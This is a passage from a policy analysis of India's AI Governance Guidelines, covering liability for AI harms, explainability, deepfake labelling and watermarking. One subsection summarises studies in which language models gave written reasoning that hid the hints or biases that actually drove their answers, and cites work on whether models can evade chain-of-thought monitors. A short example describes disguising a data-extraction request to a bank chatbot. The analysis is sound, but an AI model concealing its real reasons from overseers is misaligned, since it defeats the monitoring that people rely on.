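The Guidelines don't clearly oblige a state government to do any of this. The principles apply "across sectors", which would naturally include welfare, but the practical advice in Part 4 is for "industry" and "regulators", and a welfare department running its own system is neither. The regulators on the committee's list cover fields such as banking, insurance, telecoms and health, and none supervises food rations. The proposed AI Governance Group would have no members from state governments either. Pattanaik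 argues that India's AI rules are aimed mostly at platforms and private companies, which seems right, and he wants a law that holds the state to the same standard.

For now, the widow's best arguments would come from the constitutional right to equality and India's food security law, both of which bind the state whether or not it uses AI. A state could also refuse, without waiting for a new law, to buy an eligibility system until the vendor has passed a field test of this kind. That would give officials a reason to reject a bad system, but a family cut off by mistake could not enforce the contract.

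## Accountability: who answers when an AI system causes harm

Accountability, the fifth sutra, requires someone to answer for what an AI system does. The two committees disagree about who that should be. The Reserve Bank of India committee made the organisation that deploys an AI system "fully accountable" for the system's decisions, however automated the system is, and did not let the organisation blame the model or algorithm. MeitY (November 2025) holds both developers and deployers accountable, and divides responsibility according to the function each performs, the risk of harm and the "due diligence conditions imposed". Due diligence is the care a firm should take to prevent harm, such as testing a model before using it.

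Accountability is broader than legal liability. The Guidelines' glossary defines it as an obligation to account for one's actions, accept responsibility and disclose results. A lender that published an honest report about its faulty credit model would partly meet that definition, even if it paid nothing to the people it had wrongly refused. Liability would require it to compensate them, or expose it to a penalty.

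The RBI committee's rule suits a regulator that supervises lenders but not most of the companies that sell them software. Customers know whom to complain to, and lenders have a strong reason to test a model before they buy it. But a lender may be unable to find the fault. The RBI committee warned that financial firms often can't see much of their vendors' internal controls, and see even less of the vendors' subcontractors. A small cooperative bank also can't make a large supplier let it inspect the model or accept liability in a contract.

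MeitY's committee includes developers among those accountable, and a developer can often fix a fault once for everyone. Under the RBI committee's rule, if 50 lenders buy the same faulty model, all 50 must answer for one supplier's mistake. But under the broader rule, an injured person faces several firms, each with a reason to blame the others.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a software firm trains a credit model mostly on data from people with monthly salaries and sells it to a lender. The lender retrains the model on its own loan records and sets the minimum score for approval. A tailor applies for ₹80,000 to buy a sewing machine. She would have repaid the loan, but the model gives her a low score because her income is irregular, and the lender refuses her. She borrows from a moneylender instead and pays ₹20,000 more in interest.

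Under the RBI committee's rule, the lender is accountable for the refusal. It might then recover money from the software firm, but that depends on their contract and needn't concern the tailor.

MeitY's committee prefers "graded liability", in which responsibility is proportional to an actor's function, the level of risk anticipated and the care taken. The committee gives no worked example, so the last column of this table is a judgement about how those criteria would apply.

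| What went wrong | RBI committee's rule | Graded liability |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm warned that it had tested the model only on salaried workers, and the lender ignored the warning | Lender | Mostly the lender |
| The software firm falsely claimed to have tested the model on self-employed people | Lender | Mostly the software firm |
| The lender's retraining caused the fault | Lender | Lender, which did some of the developing |
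| Both firms took reasonable care, and the model made one of its expected errors | Lender | Possibly nobody |

The two rules differ most when both firms were careful. Every credit model turns down some people who would have repaid, and if care counts in a firm's favour, graded liability could leave the tailor to bear the whole loss. A decent argument for making the lender pay is that it profits from the model's correct decisions and can spread the cost of the errors over all its loans. But lenders have never had to compensate every good borrower a loan officer misjudged, and it would be odd to start only because they now use a model.

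Dividing liability can also leave an injured person without full compensation. Suppose a court holds the software firm 60% responsible and the lender 40%. If each owes only its own share and the software firm has gone bankrupt, the tailor gets ₹8,000 of her ₹20,000. Under joint and several liability, a rule that lets a claimant collect the full amount from any responsible party, she could get all of it from the lender. MeitY's committee doesn't say which rule it means. The best arrangement would probably combine the two committees' ideas by having the lender pay the tailor in full and letting it recover the software firm's share.

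The phrase "level of risk anticipated" could also cause a problem if it means the risk that a firm itself foresaw, because a firm that never looked for problems could then owe less than one that studied them. The sutra's phrase "risk of harm" is safer. A regulator could avoid the problem by asking what a careful firm would have foreseen.

### What the borrower would have to prove

The Guidelines don't set a burden of proof. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused her loss. Under the RBI committee's rule, the tailor would have to show that the refusal was wrong and cost her money, but not whose mistake it was. Graded liability adds questions about what each firm did, what risks it should have expected and how careful it was.

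The firms hold nearly all the evidence on those questions, and some of the evidence needed may not exist. The RBI committee called tracing the data behind models critical for accountability, but found that most financial firms had no system for doing it. Few of those using AI kept audit logs. If the lender has replaced the model since the refusal, perhaps nobody can reconstruct what happened.

It is also hard to prove that someone would have repaid a loan she never received. The tailor's best evidence might be that she repaid the moneylender's loan, which had a higher interest rate.

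Part 4 of the Guidelines asks developers and deployers to "demonstrate compliance" with the law when agencies or sectoral regulators call on them to. This rightly makes firms do the work of proving compliance, but an injured person can't make the request herself. A modest reform would require lenders to give their records and test results to any loan applicant who can show that a mistake was plausible.

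She would still need a law to sue under. The Guidelines include an illustrative table that matches AI harms to existing statutes, but it does not list wrongly refused loans. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers deficient services, and MeitY's committee suggests using it against AI systems that mis-sell financial products. But the Act protects people who buy goods or pay for services, and an applicant whom the lender turned away may have done neither. The RBI committee's promise of compensation has a similar weakness, because its formal recommendation covers losses suffered by "customers". That term plainly includes someone whose own bank wrongly blocked her payment, but it may not include the tailor.

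The official explainer acknowledges "insufficient clarity" about how to attribute liability among developers, deployers and end users. The Guidelines' action plan lists "clear liability regimes" as a short-term task and amending the law as a medium-term one. That order may be hard to keep, because MeitY's committee also says the IT Act needs amending to make liability clear.

### Section 79 and content that a machine wrote

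The lender in this example could not rely on section 79, the IT Act's best-known protection, because refusing a loan is the lender's own decision. Section 79 matters more for chatbots, image generators and the platforms that carry their output.

Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content. The Act defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to that record. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) summarises the conditions for this protection. The intermediary must not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the information. It must also exercise due diligence and follow the government's rules. It loses the protection if it helps someone commit an unlawful act, or if it leaves unlawful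 content up after a court order or government notice.

Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague, then posts it on a social network. The network is carrying content that a user supplied, which is the situation section 79 was written for. The company behind the generator has a weaker claim to section 79 immunity. It could argue that the picture belongs to the man because he wrote the prompt, but its own model produced the image. MeitY's committee doubted that the immunity covers many of the systems that create or alter content. *Algorithmic Masquerade* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes the same strain on the law, since generative systems recreate data and do not simply host it.

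A chatbot can pass on other people's content or produce its own. If it shows a newspaper's paragraph word for word, it resembles a search engine. If it summarises the paragraph and invents a criminal conviction for someone mentioned there, the false statement comes from the model. Losing the immunity would not by itself make the company liable, because the person defamed would still have to show that the company broke a law.

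In February 2026 the government amended the rules under the IT Act. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), intermediaries must now take reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating or spreading unlawful AI-generated content, and must label lawful AI-generated content. Intermediaries that don't comply lose their section 79 immunity. A duty to stop users from creating content makes sense only if some services that generate content count as intermediaries. But a service can meet the definition of an intermediary and still fail the conditions for immunity, so the amendment doesn't settle the committee's doubt.

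In July 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether the government would issue guidelines separating AI services that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Minister Jitin Prasada replied that the answer depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs. That is a defensible reading of the Act, but it means a company has to find out from a court whether it has the immunity.

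Larger changes are under discussion. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported in April 2026 that a new government body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was set to push for a single legal framework that would include developers of language models. In November, officials told Business Standard that the government was considering withdrawing blanket immunity for social media platforms that use algorithms to rank or promote content. They reasoned that such a platform plays an active role in what people see. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to a company whose model writes the content. The talks were preliminary, and the officials said the change would require amending the IT Act. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights group, noted that the reported discussions also covered closer oversight of social media platforms.

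The government has been slower to publish its own proposals. On 8 October 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and said technology companies must take on significant responsibility for preventing harm (Free Press Journal, *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

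### Six ways to put pressure on firms

While liability remains unsettled, MeitY's committee relies heavily on other forms of accountability. Courts cannot enforce voluntary commitments, so the committee proposes six mechanisms to make firms feel "meaningful pressure to comply". The last column is partly inferred from the committee's brief descriptions.

| Mechanism | What happens | Source of the pressure |
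|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | A firm publishes test results, impact assessments or the steps it took to reduce risk | Scrutiny by the public and other firms |
| Self-certification | Auditors or standards bodies validate a firm's results | Buyers who prefer certified products |
| Internal policies | A firm writes its commitments into its terms of service | Customers who hold it to those terms |
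| Committee hearings | Regulators and parliamentary committees question firms | Bad publicity and the threat of new rules |
| Peer monitoring | Competitors and civil society groups report violations | Exposure by outsiders |
| Techno-legal measures | Designers build compliance into the system | The system itself, which blocks or records a violation |

A transparency report's usefulness depends on which facts the firm chooses to include. The lender could describe how its engineers attacked the model to find security flaws, but leave out how many self-employed applicants it refused. Part 4 also lets firms send sensitive or proprietary reports to regulators in confidence. This protects trade secrets but removes the public scrutiny that was supposed to put pressure on firms.

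Certification is voluntary, but it could still have some force. The committee expects an outside body to check the results, despite the name "self-certification". The Consumer Protection Act might apply if a firm advertised a certificate it hadn't earned, since the committee lists that Act as the remedy for misleading advertisements about an AI service's performance. However, firms usually choose and pay their own auditors, which weakens the check.

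Terms of service could give customers a promise to enforce. If a lender's terms promised that a person would review every blocked payment, a customer whose payment was blocked without review could complain that the lender had broken the contract. But the lender writes the terms and could promise only to "endeavour" to review blocked payments.

Hearings and peer monitoring work best against well-known companies with visible products. Anybody can test a public chatbot and post its mistakes online. But people outside a small finance company can't see a pattern in its loan refusals, and a parliamentary committee is unlikely to summon the company. Rival lenders might notice a fault in a model they also use, but they would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

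Techno-legal measures are the most promising of the six for someone like the tailor. A lending system could block a rejection until it had saved the model version, the data used and the main reason for the decision. That would preserve the evidence she needs, even if the lender didn't care about its reputation. However, engineers can only automate precise rules, which excludes a duty as general as "take reasonable care".

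None of these mechanisms compensates anyone who is harmed. The committee presents them as a first step, after which "binding legal enforcement may be necessary". For some online services, binding enforcement could come soon. A government official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might issue a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). Intermediaries could then face legal action for ignoring a ministry code that was nominally voluntary. The rule would not affect a lender's credit decisions.

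### Whether firms must handle complaints

A complaint to the lender would cost the tailor much less than a lawsuit, and it might get her the loan. MeitY's committee wants organisations that deploy AI to set up channels for "grievance redressal", the usual Indian term for handling complaints. These channels should be easy to find and work in several languages and formats. People should be able to complain without fear of retaliation, and organisations should answer within a reasonable time and use what they learn to improve their products. The committee wants these channels kept separate from the national incident database, which is meant for studying harms.

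It is less clear whether any of this is compulsory. The recommendations on accountability include an instruction to "mandate" complaint mechanisms, and the official explainer uses the same word. Part 4, however, lists a complaint mechanism among the practices by which developers and deployers "should be guided". In a passage about voluntary measures, the chapter on risk gives complaint mechanisms as an example of the "basic commitments" that might be enough for low-risk applications.

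These passages are compatible if "mandate" is advice to the government about a future rule and Part 4 describes what firms should do in the meantime. On that reading, the Guidelines don't oblige anyone to answer a complaint. Other laws already require some firms to do so, including the IT Rules, which cover intermediaries.

Part 4 also extends the advice to developers, which is useful because the lender can reverse the tailor's refusal but can't repair the model for the software firm's other customers. If lenders could report faults to the firm, and it had to respond, one complaint might help borrowers elsewhere.

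The committee sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't say what a firm must do if the complaint is justified. The RBI committee, which was somewhat more demanding, wanted customers to be able to take any problem with AI to a human representative and lenders to tell customers about their rights. An appeal beyond the lender would go to a regulator, since MeitY's committee expects sectoral regulators to handle grievances in their own fields.

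The rules on deepfakes are much firmer. In August 2026 the government said it had shortened the time limits for removing unlawful content, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Officials told Business Standard that they were likely to propose letting people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and non-consensual images of themselves, because most such removals now require a police complaint or a court order. A lender can't correct a credit decision as fast as a platform can delete a picture, but a regulator could still require that a person reconsider a refusal within, say, ten days and give reasons.

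### Leniency for a first mistake

The Reserve Bank of India committee treated compensation for customers separately from penalties for lenders. It called customer protection "non-negotiable" and wanted lenders to always compensate losses, including those caused by autonomous systems. But it wanted supervisors to be "tolerant" of a first or one-off error. A lender that had followed the prescribed safeguards, including incident reports, independent audits and attempts to make its own system fail, would get a reasonable chance to correct the problem before facing penalties. This leniency would not extend to repeated breaches, gross negligence or a failure to fix known faults.

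The committee argued that AI systems are probabilistic, so even a careful lender will make some errors. If supervisors punished every error, developers might restrict their systems so heavily that the systems became much less useful.

MeitY's committee quoted this recommendation but didn't fully endorse it. It accepted that sectoral regulators may choose their own enforcement strategies, but emphasised that the "rule of law is paramount" and that enforcement should focus on preventing harm while leaving room for responsible innovation. This is milder than a rejection, since the final text leaves the RBI free to be lenient and four people sat on both committees. The committee doesn't explain the "rule of law" phrase further. It probably means that a supervisor can be lenient where it has discretion, but can't excuse a firm from a duty that Parliament imposed.

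The main objection to leniency is that it weakens deterrence. If supervisors detect one failure in four, a lender can expect its first penalty after about four failures. If they forgive the first failure they detect, it can expect that penalty after about eight. The RBI committee's conditions reduce this problem, because a lender that conceals its failures hasn't met the requirement to report them. The conditions would also exclude many lenders at present, since only about a quarter of the firms that responded to the committee had formal processes for dealing with AI incidents. The prospect of leniency could encourage the rest to create these processes.

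A "first" error is also harder to define for a model than for a loan officer. If a lender handles 2,000 applications a day and a fault causes it to wrongly refuse 1% of them, it turns away 600 people in a month. The RBI committee doesn't say whether that is one aberration or 600, or whether the count restarts when the lender installs a new model. If 20 lenders bought the model from the same supplier, each could claim a first error.

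Leniency is easiest to defend where the people harmed are reliably compensated. A bank that has to refund every payment its fraud system wrongly blocked already has a financial reason to fix the system, so a penalty adds less. A lender that wrongly refuses loans may never pay anything, because few applicants can prove how much money they lost. The threat of a penalty is then the main deterrent, and a supervisor should be slower to waive it. The supervisor should do so only if, at a minimum, the lender found and reported the fault itself and offered a new decision to everyone it wrongly refused.

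## Understandable by Design: what must be explained, and to whom

A borrower who thinks an AI system wrongly refused her a loan can't argue her case without some idea of how the lender reached its decision. The sixth sutra, Understandable by Design, is meant to give her one. MeitY (November 2025) calls understandability "a core design feature, not an afterthought", and asks for clear explanations and disclosures about three things:

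- how the system works
- what it means for the user
- what outcomes the deployer intends

To explain how a credit model works, a lender could tell applicants that it predicts repayment from income and past loans. To explain what the model means for them, it might say that a score below 0.5 leads to a refusal, which a human reviewer can reconsider. The intended outcome might be fewer defaults, or more loans to small shopkeepers. Asking about the intended outcome separately is useful because a model can work exactly as described and still serve a purpose that customers would object to, such as finding the people who will accept the highest interest rate.

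The Reserve Bank of India committee wanted AI systems to have disclosures, without saying for whom, and wanted "the entities deploying them" to understand the outcomes. MeitY's committee replaced the deployer with users and regulators. This helps the borrower, but the sixth sutra no longer mentions the deployer's understanding, which the human oversight in People First depends on. A loan officer who doesn't understand why a loan was refused can't explain the refusal or notice that it is wrong.

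It is also unclear who counts as a user. When a bank uses a system to screen loan applications, the user is arguably the loan officer. The widow in Telangana who lost her rice ration did not use Samagra Vedika herself; officials did. But the phrase "what it means for the user" would have little point if it covered only the staff who operate a system. Regulators should read "user" to include the person the decision is about.

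### Three terms in the glossary

The Guidelines' glossary separates three ideas that people often treat as one. The questions in the last column are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning in the glossary | A question about a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | How easily users comprehend what an AI system does and produces | Can the borrower say in her own words why the lender refused her? |
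| Explainability | A system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand | Can the system show that missed payments lowered her score? |
| Transparency | Making information about a system available to the people concerned, in a form they can understand | Does the lender tell applicants that it uses a model, and what data the model relies on? |

If a lender's model lists the factors behind every refusal, the system is explainable, but it isn't transparent if the lender keeps those lists to itself. A borrower who receives a list full of terms like "revolving utilisation ratio" may still not understand why she was refused. Understandability depends on the reader, so the only way to establish it is to test the explanation on actual borrowers.

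### Explaining one decision with Shapley values

A common method for explaining a single decision uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For a credit model, the method divides the change in an applicant's score among the facts about her.

Suppose the model knows at most two facts about a borrower, that she has a low income (A) and that she has missed payments (B):

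| What the model knows | Approval score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.6 |
| Only A, low income | 0.5 |
| Only B, missed payments | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.2 |

The effect of each fact depends on when the model learns it. If it learns about her income first, the score falls by 0.1, and the missed payments then lower it by another 0.3. If it learns about the missed payments first, they lower the score by 0.2, and her income lowers it by another 0.2. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect over both orders:

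- Low income: (−0.1 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = −0.15
- Missed payments: (−0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = −0.25

The two values add up to −0.4, the fall in the score from 0.6 to 0.2. Together the facts lower the score by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits that extra drop equally between them.

The borrower learns from this that her missed payments counted for more than her income. If she has never missed a payment, she has something specific to dispute.

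A list of factors doesn't tell the borrower how to get the loan. The −0.25 compares a borrower who missed payments with one whose payment history the model doesn't know, so she can't add 0.25 to her score of 0.2 and conclude that a clean record would have given her 0.45. None of the four scores covers a borrower with a clean record. To find that score, the lender would have to run the model again with the same income and no missed payments. The result, known as a counterfactual explanation, is often more useful to a borrower than a list of factors.

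Shapley values also can't show whether the decision was fair. If the model uses low income partly as a stand-in for caste or region, the explanation will still read "low income". Shapley values describe what moved the score, which may not be what makes people default.

The numbers also depend on which applicants the lender compares her with. The starting score of 0.6 is an average over some group of applicants. If self-employed applicants average 0.4 and the lender compares her only with them, the fall to be explained is 0.2 instead of 0.4. Real models are also harder to analyse. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations to score, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. The software also often has to fill in the "unknown" facts with other applicants' data, which can produce implausible applicants, such as a labourer with a company director's mortgage.

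Even so, this is much better than no explanation, and few of the financial firms in the RBI committee's surveys used such tools.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write an explanation that is much easier to read than a list of Shapley values. But the explanation is more output from the same model, and it may not describe what produced the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation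 isn't necessarily more honest.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. Some models gave the same answer to both questions and supported it with a plausible argument each time. The researchers put the rate of such rationalisation at 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on this test but badly on the one with hints, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either result.

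Hiring is closer to the decisions the sutra is about. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), language models screened CVs for jobs with realistic company descriptions. They favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so an employer who checked only the explanations would have missed it.

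Written reasoning is more reliable when a model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing in such cases. Working out a repayment schedule over 20 years may be such a task. Preferring one CV to another probably isn't, since a model can form a preference without writing anything down.

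AI companies have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may do better or worse. An employer that tests a hiring tool for bias with paired CVs can check the tool's explanations at the same time. If changing the surname changes the decision but the explanation doesn't mention the surname, the explanation is incomplete.

### What "technically feasible" excuses

The Guidelines call for explanations only "to the extent technically feasible", a limit the RBI committee's version doesn't contain. As written, the limit applies to every explanation the sutra calls for. But technology is an obstacle only to explaining how a system works. It may be impossible to trace exactly how a large language model arrived at an answer, but a lender using one can still tell an applicant that she can ask for a review, and can state what it bought the model to achieve.

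How much a lender can explain also depends on which system it chooses. Suppose it can buy either a scorecard that adds up points for ten facts or a neural network that predicts defaults slightly better. If it buys the network, it may be unable to fully explain each refusal, which it could have done with the scorecard. If regulators judge whether an explanation is feasible only after the purchase, a lender can avoid the duty to explain by choosing an opaque model.

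The words "not an afterthought" are a good reason to judge feasibility when the lender chooses a model. This wouldn't always favour the scorecard, because the network might approve thousands more people who would repay. But then the lender is justifying its choice by accuracy, and it should have to produce the figures. Cost and trade secrets aren't technical limits either, so a vendor that refuses to reveal which data its model uses has made a commercial decision.

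The Guidelines don't specify who decides whether an explanation is feasible. Presumably the deployer decides first, and a sectoral regulator can challenge that decision when it asks the deployer to demonstrate compliance. The committee wants the AI Safety Institute to promote explainability tools, so the institute could also publish a list of methods that work for each type of model. A deployer who claimed that an explanation was infeasible would then have to say why the listed methods had failed.

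For now there is little to enforce. Part 4 of the Guidelines recommends transparency in general terms, including transparency reports, but does not advise firms to explain individual decisions. Part 2 comes closest, suggesting techno-legal measures for "transparency in automated decisions that have an impact on life or livelihood". This would clearly cover welfare decisions and should cover many loan decisions too.

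### Labels on AI-generated content

The sutra also calls for disclosures, the simplest of which is that AI made something. India now has binding rules on this. The Guidelines discuss AI-generated content without mentioning the sixth sutra, so the connection is an inference from the word "disclosures".

MeitY (2026) issued the amendments to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They apply to "synthetically generated information", which SCC Online (2026) describes as computer-generated or computer-altered audio, images or video that seem real and show a person or event people are likely to mistake for a real one. The definition excludes obvious cartoons, as well as good-faith edits such as colour correction and noise reduction, as long as they don't change the meaning.

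The labelling rules don't cover text either, so a court judgment invented by a chatbot doesn't need a label. Yet in August 2026 minister Jitin Prasada included synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes, IANS reported.

The labelling duties fall on two groups of intermediaries:

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Services with tools for creating or altering such content | Use reasonable technical measures to block unlawful content; label the rest; embed metadata that identifies the tool, where technically feasible; prevent users from removing the label or metadata |
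| Large social media platforms | Ask users before publication whether their content is synthetic; check the answer by technical means; label synthetic content prominently |

Services must block unlawful content even if it is labelled. This includes forged documents, fake nude pictures of real people, and false depictions of real people or events that are likely to deceive. Parody is harder to classify because whether it deceives can depend on the label. A realistic video of a politician singing badly may deceive nobody while it is labelled, but may become unlawful if someone crops out the label and reposts it.

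The rules also cut the time that platforms have to remove content. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* lists the limits, and IANS gives the earlier figures for two of them:

| What the platform receives | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 3 hours (previously 36) |
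| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours (previously 24) |
| Certain other requests to remove prohibited content | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 7 days |

On paper, a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself can complain to the platform and expect it to remove the picture within two hours, although officials have said that most such removals still go through the police or the courts. She needs the picture removed quickly because other people can copy it within minutes.

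The two-hour deadline is riskier for other content, because it leaves little time to find out whether a video of a politician is fake or real but embarrassing. Platforms have a strong incentive to remove content when in doubt, because they can lose their legal immunity by leaving unlawful content up but not by removing content under the rules.

The ministry is still adjusting the label requirements. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes that an October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of an image, but the final rules dropped this. They require only that the label be prominent. In April 2026 the ministry proposed that it stay visible "throughout the duration of the content", according to ThePrint. This would help when someone cuts a clip from the middle of a long video, because the clip would not include a notice shown only in the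 opening seconds.

### How watermarks and provenance records fail

People can crop out a visible label or cut off a spoken notice. Embedded metadata can also be lost, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many apps strip it when users upload a picture. NDTV is therefore too optimistic in presenting the metadata as an "unerasable mark" that solves the problem of removable labels. The rules call the metadata "permanent", but a legal duty can't prevent its removal. Bar and Bench (2026) notes that the duty to embed it applies only where technically feasible, so binding law has an escape clause like the sutra's.

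A more secure kind of metadata is a signed provenance record. The Guidelines cite the main industry standard for these, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It works roughly like this:

1. The camera or AI tool writes a record of how it made the file.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key.
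4. Viewing software checks the signature and recomputes the hash. A mismatch means that someone has changed the content since the signing.

Such a record is very difficult to forge but easy to delete. A valid signature also does not prove that a picture is true. Someone could photograph a fake displayed on a good screen, and the signature would correctly show that the camera took the photograph.

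A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An image generator can make tiny changes to thousands of pixels according to a secret key. Viewers don't notice them, but a detector with the key can test whether the pattern is there. The watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture, but heavy compression or running the image through another AI model can damage it. Detection often depends on the company that holds the key, so a platform may be unable to read another company's marks. People who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. A forger may also be able to add one to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

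NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes between tracking where content came from, using watermarks and metadata, and detecting synthetic content. The Indian rules depend on both. If a user uploads an unmarked fake and declares it genuine, the platform has to judge from the content alone and will sometimes be wrong.

Labels can make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 videos are AI-generated and platforms label 150 of them. Of the 850 videos without a label, 50 are fake, or about 6%. Viewers who have learned to look for labels may trust all 850.

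MeitY's committee recognised some of these limits, warning that malicious actors can bypass attribution tools and that tracing content can threaten citizens' privacy. A signed record that proves a video of police violence is genuine could also lead the police to whoever filmed it. The committee wanted experts to develop global standards "with a focus on certifying information as genuine", whereas the 2026 rules concentrate on marking synthetic content. Certification avoids the problem of the 50 unlabelled fakes, since nobody has to catch them, but it could make honest people look suspicious if their phones are too old to sign a video.

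### Many languages and uneven literacy

An explanation or label in English is of little use to someone who reads only Odia, and a written one is no use to someone who can't read. India's Constitution lists 22 languages, and people speak many more. The Guidelines recommend offering complaint channels in several languages and formats, but don't recommend the same for explanations. A borrower could therefore complain in her own language about a loan refusal that the lender explained only in English.

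The 2026 rules require a spoken disclosure before synthetic audio and a visible label on synthetic images, so a person who can't read is better protected from a cloned voice than from a fake picture. A standard symbol on images would help once people learned what it meant.

The RBI committee paid more attention to this group. It wanted voice services in Indian languages for people with low digital literacy, and campaigns to teach customers how lenders use AI. It also suggested that banks make AI voice calls only from verified phone numbers in the 1601 series, so that customers could check the number instead of relying on how the voice sounded.

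A voice assistant could tell a borrower in Odia, "Your missed payments counted most, and your income counted too." Unlike a printed letter, it could repeat the answer, use simpler words and take questions. But if a language model makes up the reasons, she may get a fluent explanation that has little to do with why she was refused. The lender should calculate the reasons from the credit model and use the assistant only to translate them, with Odia speakers checking the translations. The lender could then ask a sample of borrowers why they were refused and what they could do about it. If most of them can't answer, the explanation has failed, even if it is accurate.

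## Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: three aims in one principle

However well a lender explains its credit model, the model also has to work, and keep working when something goes wrong. The seventh sutra covers this, and adds a concern for the environment. MeitY (November 2025) combines three aims in it:

- **Safety:** safeguards that minimise the risk of harm
- **Resilience:** robust systems that can detect anomalies and give early warning of trouble
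- **Sustainability:** AI development that is environmentally responsible and sparing with resources, with encouragement for smaller, "lightweight" models

In the one-line summary of its version, reproduced in FinTech BizNews' *7 Sutras For AI Adoption In Financial Sector*, the Reserve Bank of India committee says AI systems should be "secure, resilient and energy efficient". Security mostly means protecting a system from attackers, while safety means protecting people from the system. MeitY's wording more clearly covers failures of safety, such as a diagnostic tool that is impossible to hack but still misses tumours.

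The RBI committee was more specific about resilience than MeitY's. According to Mondaq, it named physical, infrastructural and cyber risks. MeitY's committee mentioned only "systemic shocks", and only in the short list of sutras. Both committees called for anomaly detection and early warnings, judging by Outlook Money's account of the RBI text.

### Where the aims pull apart

Safety can conflict with resilience when a system malfunctions. Suppose the AI model that screens payments for fraud starts giving erratic results. Stopping all payments would prevent fraud, but people couldn't buy medicine. Letting payments through unchecked would keep the network running but allow fraud. A bank could keep an older set of fixed rules in reserve and use them, with a limit of perhaps ₹5,000 per payment, until engineers repair the model. Backups cost money and use energy, however. A hospital that runs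 a second server in another city in case of floods is more resilient but uses more electricity.

The advice to prefer small models raises a harder conflict, because a small model usually needs less electricity per answer but may be easier to trick. An attacker who wants a bank's chatbot to reveal customer data might hide the request in a long story that mixes Hindi and English, and a larger model may be better at recognising the request.

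In the bias tests by Vedula and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was cautious about particular words but not about hints. An attacker could try to exploit this by avoiding the words that a model has learned to refuse. But a model's size is a poor guide by itself, since the smaller of two models in the *IndiCASA* tests showed less caste bias. Both sets of tests measured bias, so they give only indirect evidence about attacks.

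Some small models may also be safer. A model that can't decode a request written in cipher can't carry it out. A fraud detector that produces only a score between 0 and 1 can't write malware, whatever an attacker types. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computer can keep using it when the internet fails.

A deployer could use some of the energy saved for extra protection. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of energy per question and a small one uses 1. Adding two more small models, one to check each question and one to check each answer, brings the total to 3. If the system also passes the hardest 20% of questions to the large model, the average rises to 5, half of what the large model would use. The deployer would have to test whether this arrangement resists attacks as well as the large model alone.

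### Six kinds of risk and two vulnerable groups

MeitY's committee sorts the risks of AI into six main categories:

- **Malicious use**, such as deepfakes, tampering with training data, and inputs designed to mislead AI in critical infrastructure
- **Bias and discrimination**, such as an employment decision based on inaccurate data
- **Transparency failures**, such as developing a system with personal data that people didn't agree to share
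- **Systemic risks**, meaning disruptions to the AI value chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation
- **Loss of control** over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety
- **National security**, including disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and lethal autonomous weapons

The categories overlap, since a cyberattack on a power grid is both a malicious use and a national security threat. They also omit the most ordinary safety failure, a system that gives wrong answers. A diagnostic tool that a hospital trains on good data, describes honestly and uses with care might still miss one tumour in twenty. Nobody would have acted maliciously or hidden anything, and it would be a stretch to call the error a loss of control. The categories also don't cover environmental damage, even though sustainability is part of the sutra.

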